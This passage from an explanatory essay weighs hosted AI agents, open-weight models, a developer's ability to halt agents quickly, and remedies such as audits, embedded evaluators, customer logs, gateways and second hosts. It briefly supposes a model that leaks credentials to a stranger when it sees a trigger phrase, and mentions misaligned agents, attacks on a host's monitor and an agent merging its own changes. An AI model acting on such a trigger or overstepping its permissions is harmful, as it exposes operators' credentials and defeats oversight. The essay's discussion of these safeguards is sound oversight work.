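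Governments can also pressure companies to stop using open-weight models. Many of the best ones are Chinese, and Cursor built one of its own models on Kimi K2.5. UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, citing CNBC, describes a US congressional report that recommends banning Chinese models from federal systems and work on federal contracts. Cursor told the committees that it would look into phasing them out. The congressional report also finds that no open US model offers the price and performance the market wants, and it proposes a national programme to build such models. A ban without that programme would leave many American operators more dependent on a few closed models.

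Open-weight models therefore limit hosts' power over large customers more than over small ones. A large company can buy hardware and hire engineers to run a model itself, whereas a charity with five employees will probably use whatever a host permits. Fraudsters can also run open-weight models, so the option to leave weakens a host's power over dangerous customers as well as legitimate ones.

### The benefit of a central brake

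The same concentration lets a developer stop many agents quickly. Suppose researchers discover that a widely used model responds to a certain phrase by sending its credentials to a stranger. If 10,000 operators run their own agents, someone has to reach all of them, and many won't read the warning right away. A developer that hosts the agents can stop serving the model within minutes. The Fable 5 suspension showed that such a stop is possible in practice, whether or not the reason for it was sound.

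Much of this power comes from serving the model and doesn't depend on hosting. But hosting could make stopping an agent less disruptive. An agent that loses its model halfway through moving a database may leave the data in two places. A host could let the agent finish the current step, or pause it and resume later.

The June suspension also had to cover everyone, because Anthropic couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. A host that knew which agents had dangerous tools, or which ran in hospitals, could stop some and spare others. But it would need to know more about its customers, which would make the privacy problem worse.

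In September 2026 OpenAI announced a pause covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by its most capable models. The pause probably applied only to work inside OpenAI, although its wording could have included customers' agents. The Associated Press reported it as a pause in training, and on 29 September OpenAI announced Dots, whose agents use tools. If the pause was internal, it is evidence that a developer will interrupt its own research after an incident, but not that it would halt the agents of paying customers, which would immediately cost it revenue.

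### Which remedies exist?

| Remedy | Risk it mainly addresses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Blind spots, break-ins | Single investigations and government tests have taken place |
| Embedded evaluators | Misaligned agents inside the developer, hidden rules | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised them |
| Logs held by customers | Hidden rules, disputes with the host | Customers can export some records, but hold the originals only if they self-host |
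| Independent gateways | Blind spots, break-ins | On sale |
| More than one host | Outages, suspensions | Possible now, at the customer's expense |

Audits have so far been narrow. Outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack looked at only one week of events. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June change, and Anthropic reports that the Center found them extraordinarily strong. Neither was a regular inspection of a hosted runtime. A host's auditor would need to check who can open customers' vaults, try attacks on the monitor, and compare the refusal rules with what the host told its customers.

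Embedded evaluators would work inside the developer for longer periods. Anthropic committed to this in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could notice things that a visitor would miss, such as staff who routinely dismiss alerts. Their usefulness will depend on who pays them and whether they can publish without the developer's permission. They may also find it harder to criticise engineers they have worked beside for two years.

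Customers can detect some abuses of the host's power by comparing their logs. One newspaper can't tell whether a refusal was a fault, but if 20 newspapers get the same refusal on the same day, they have good evidence of a rule. No organization appears to collect such reports from operators yet. A consumer group or trade association could do it cheaply, using only the error messages and not the content.

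An independent gateway keeps credentials away from the developer and applies rules that the developer can't change. It is most useful for payments, deletions and other actions that nobody can undo. But if most operators choose the same gateway company, that company becomes an attractive target for attackers and a shared point of failure. The gateway also can't help when the model is unavailable.

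A second host is the best protection against outages and sudden suspensions, as long as it doesn't depend on the same things as the first. If two hosts are each down 0.1% of the time and fail independently, both are down at the same time for about half a minute a year. If a tenth of each host's downtime comes from a cloud provider they share, that rises to at least 53 minutes. Buying Claude from both Anthropic and Amazon wouldn't have helped in June, since both lost the same model.

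The second host needs regular testing. The software company could run its build-repair agent there one night a month, with that host's own token and limits, and check that the agent still can't merge its own changes. Otherwise the company may first discover a missing permission rule during an outage, when everyone is rushing to get the agent working again.
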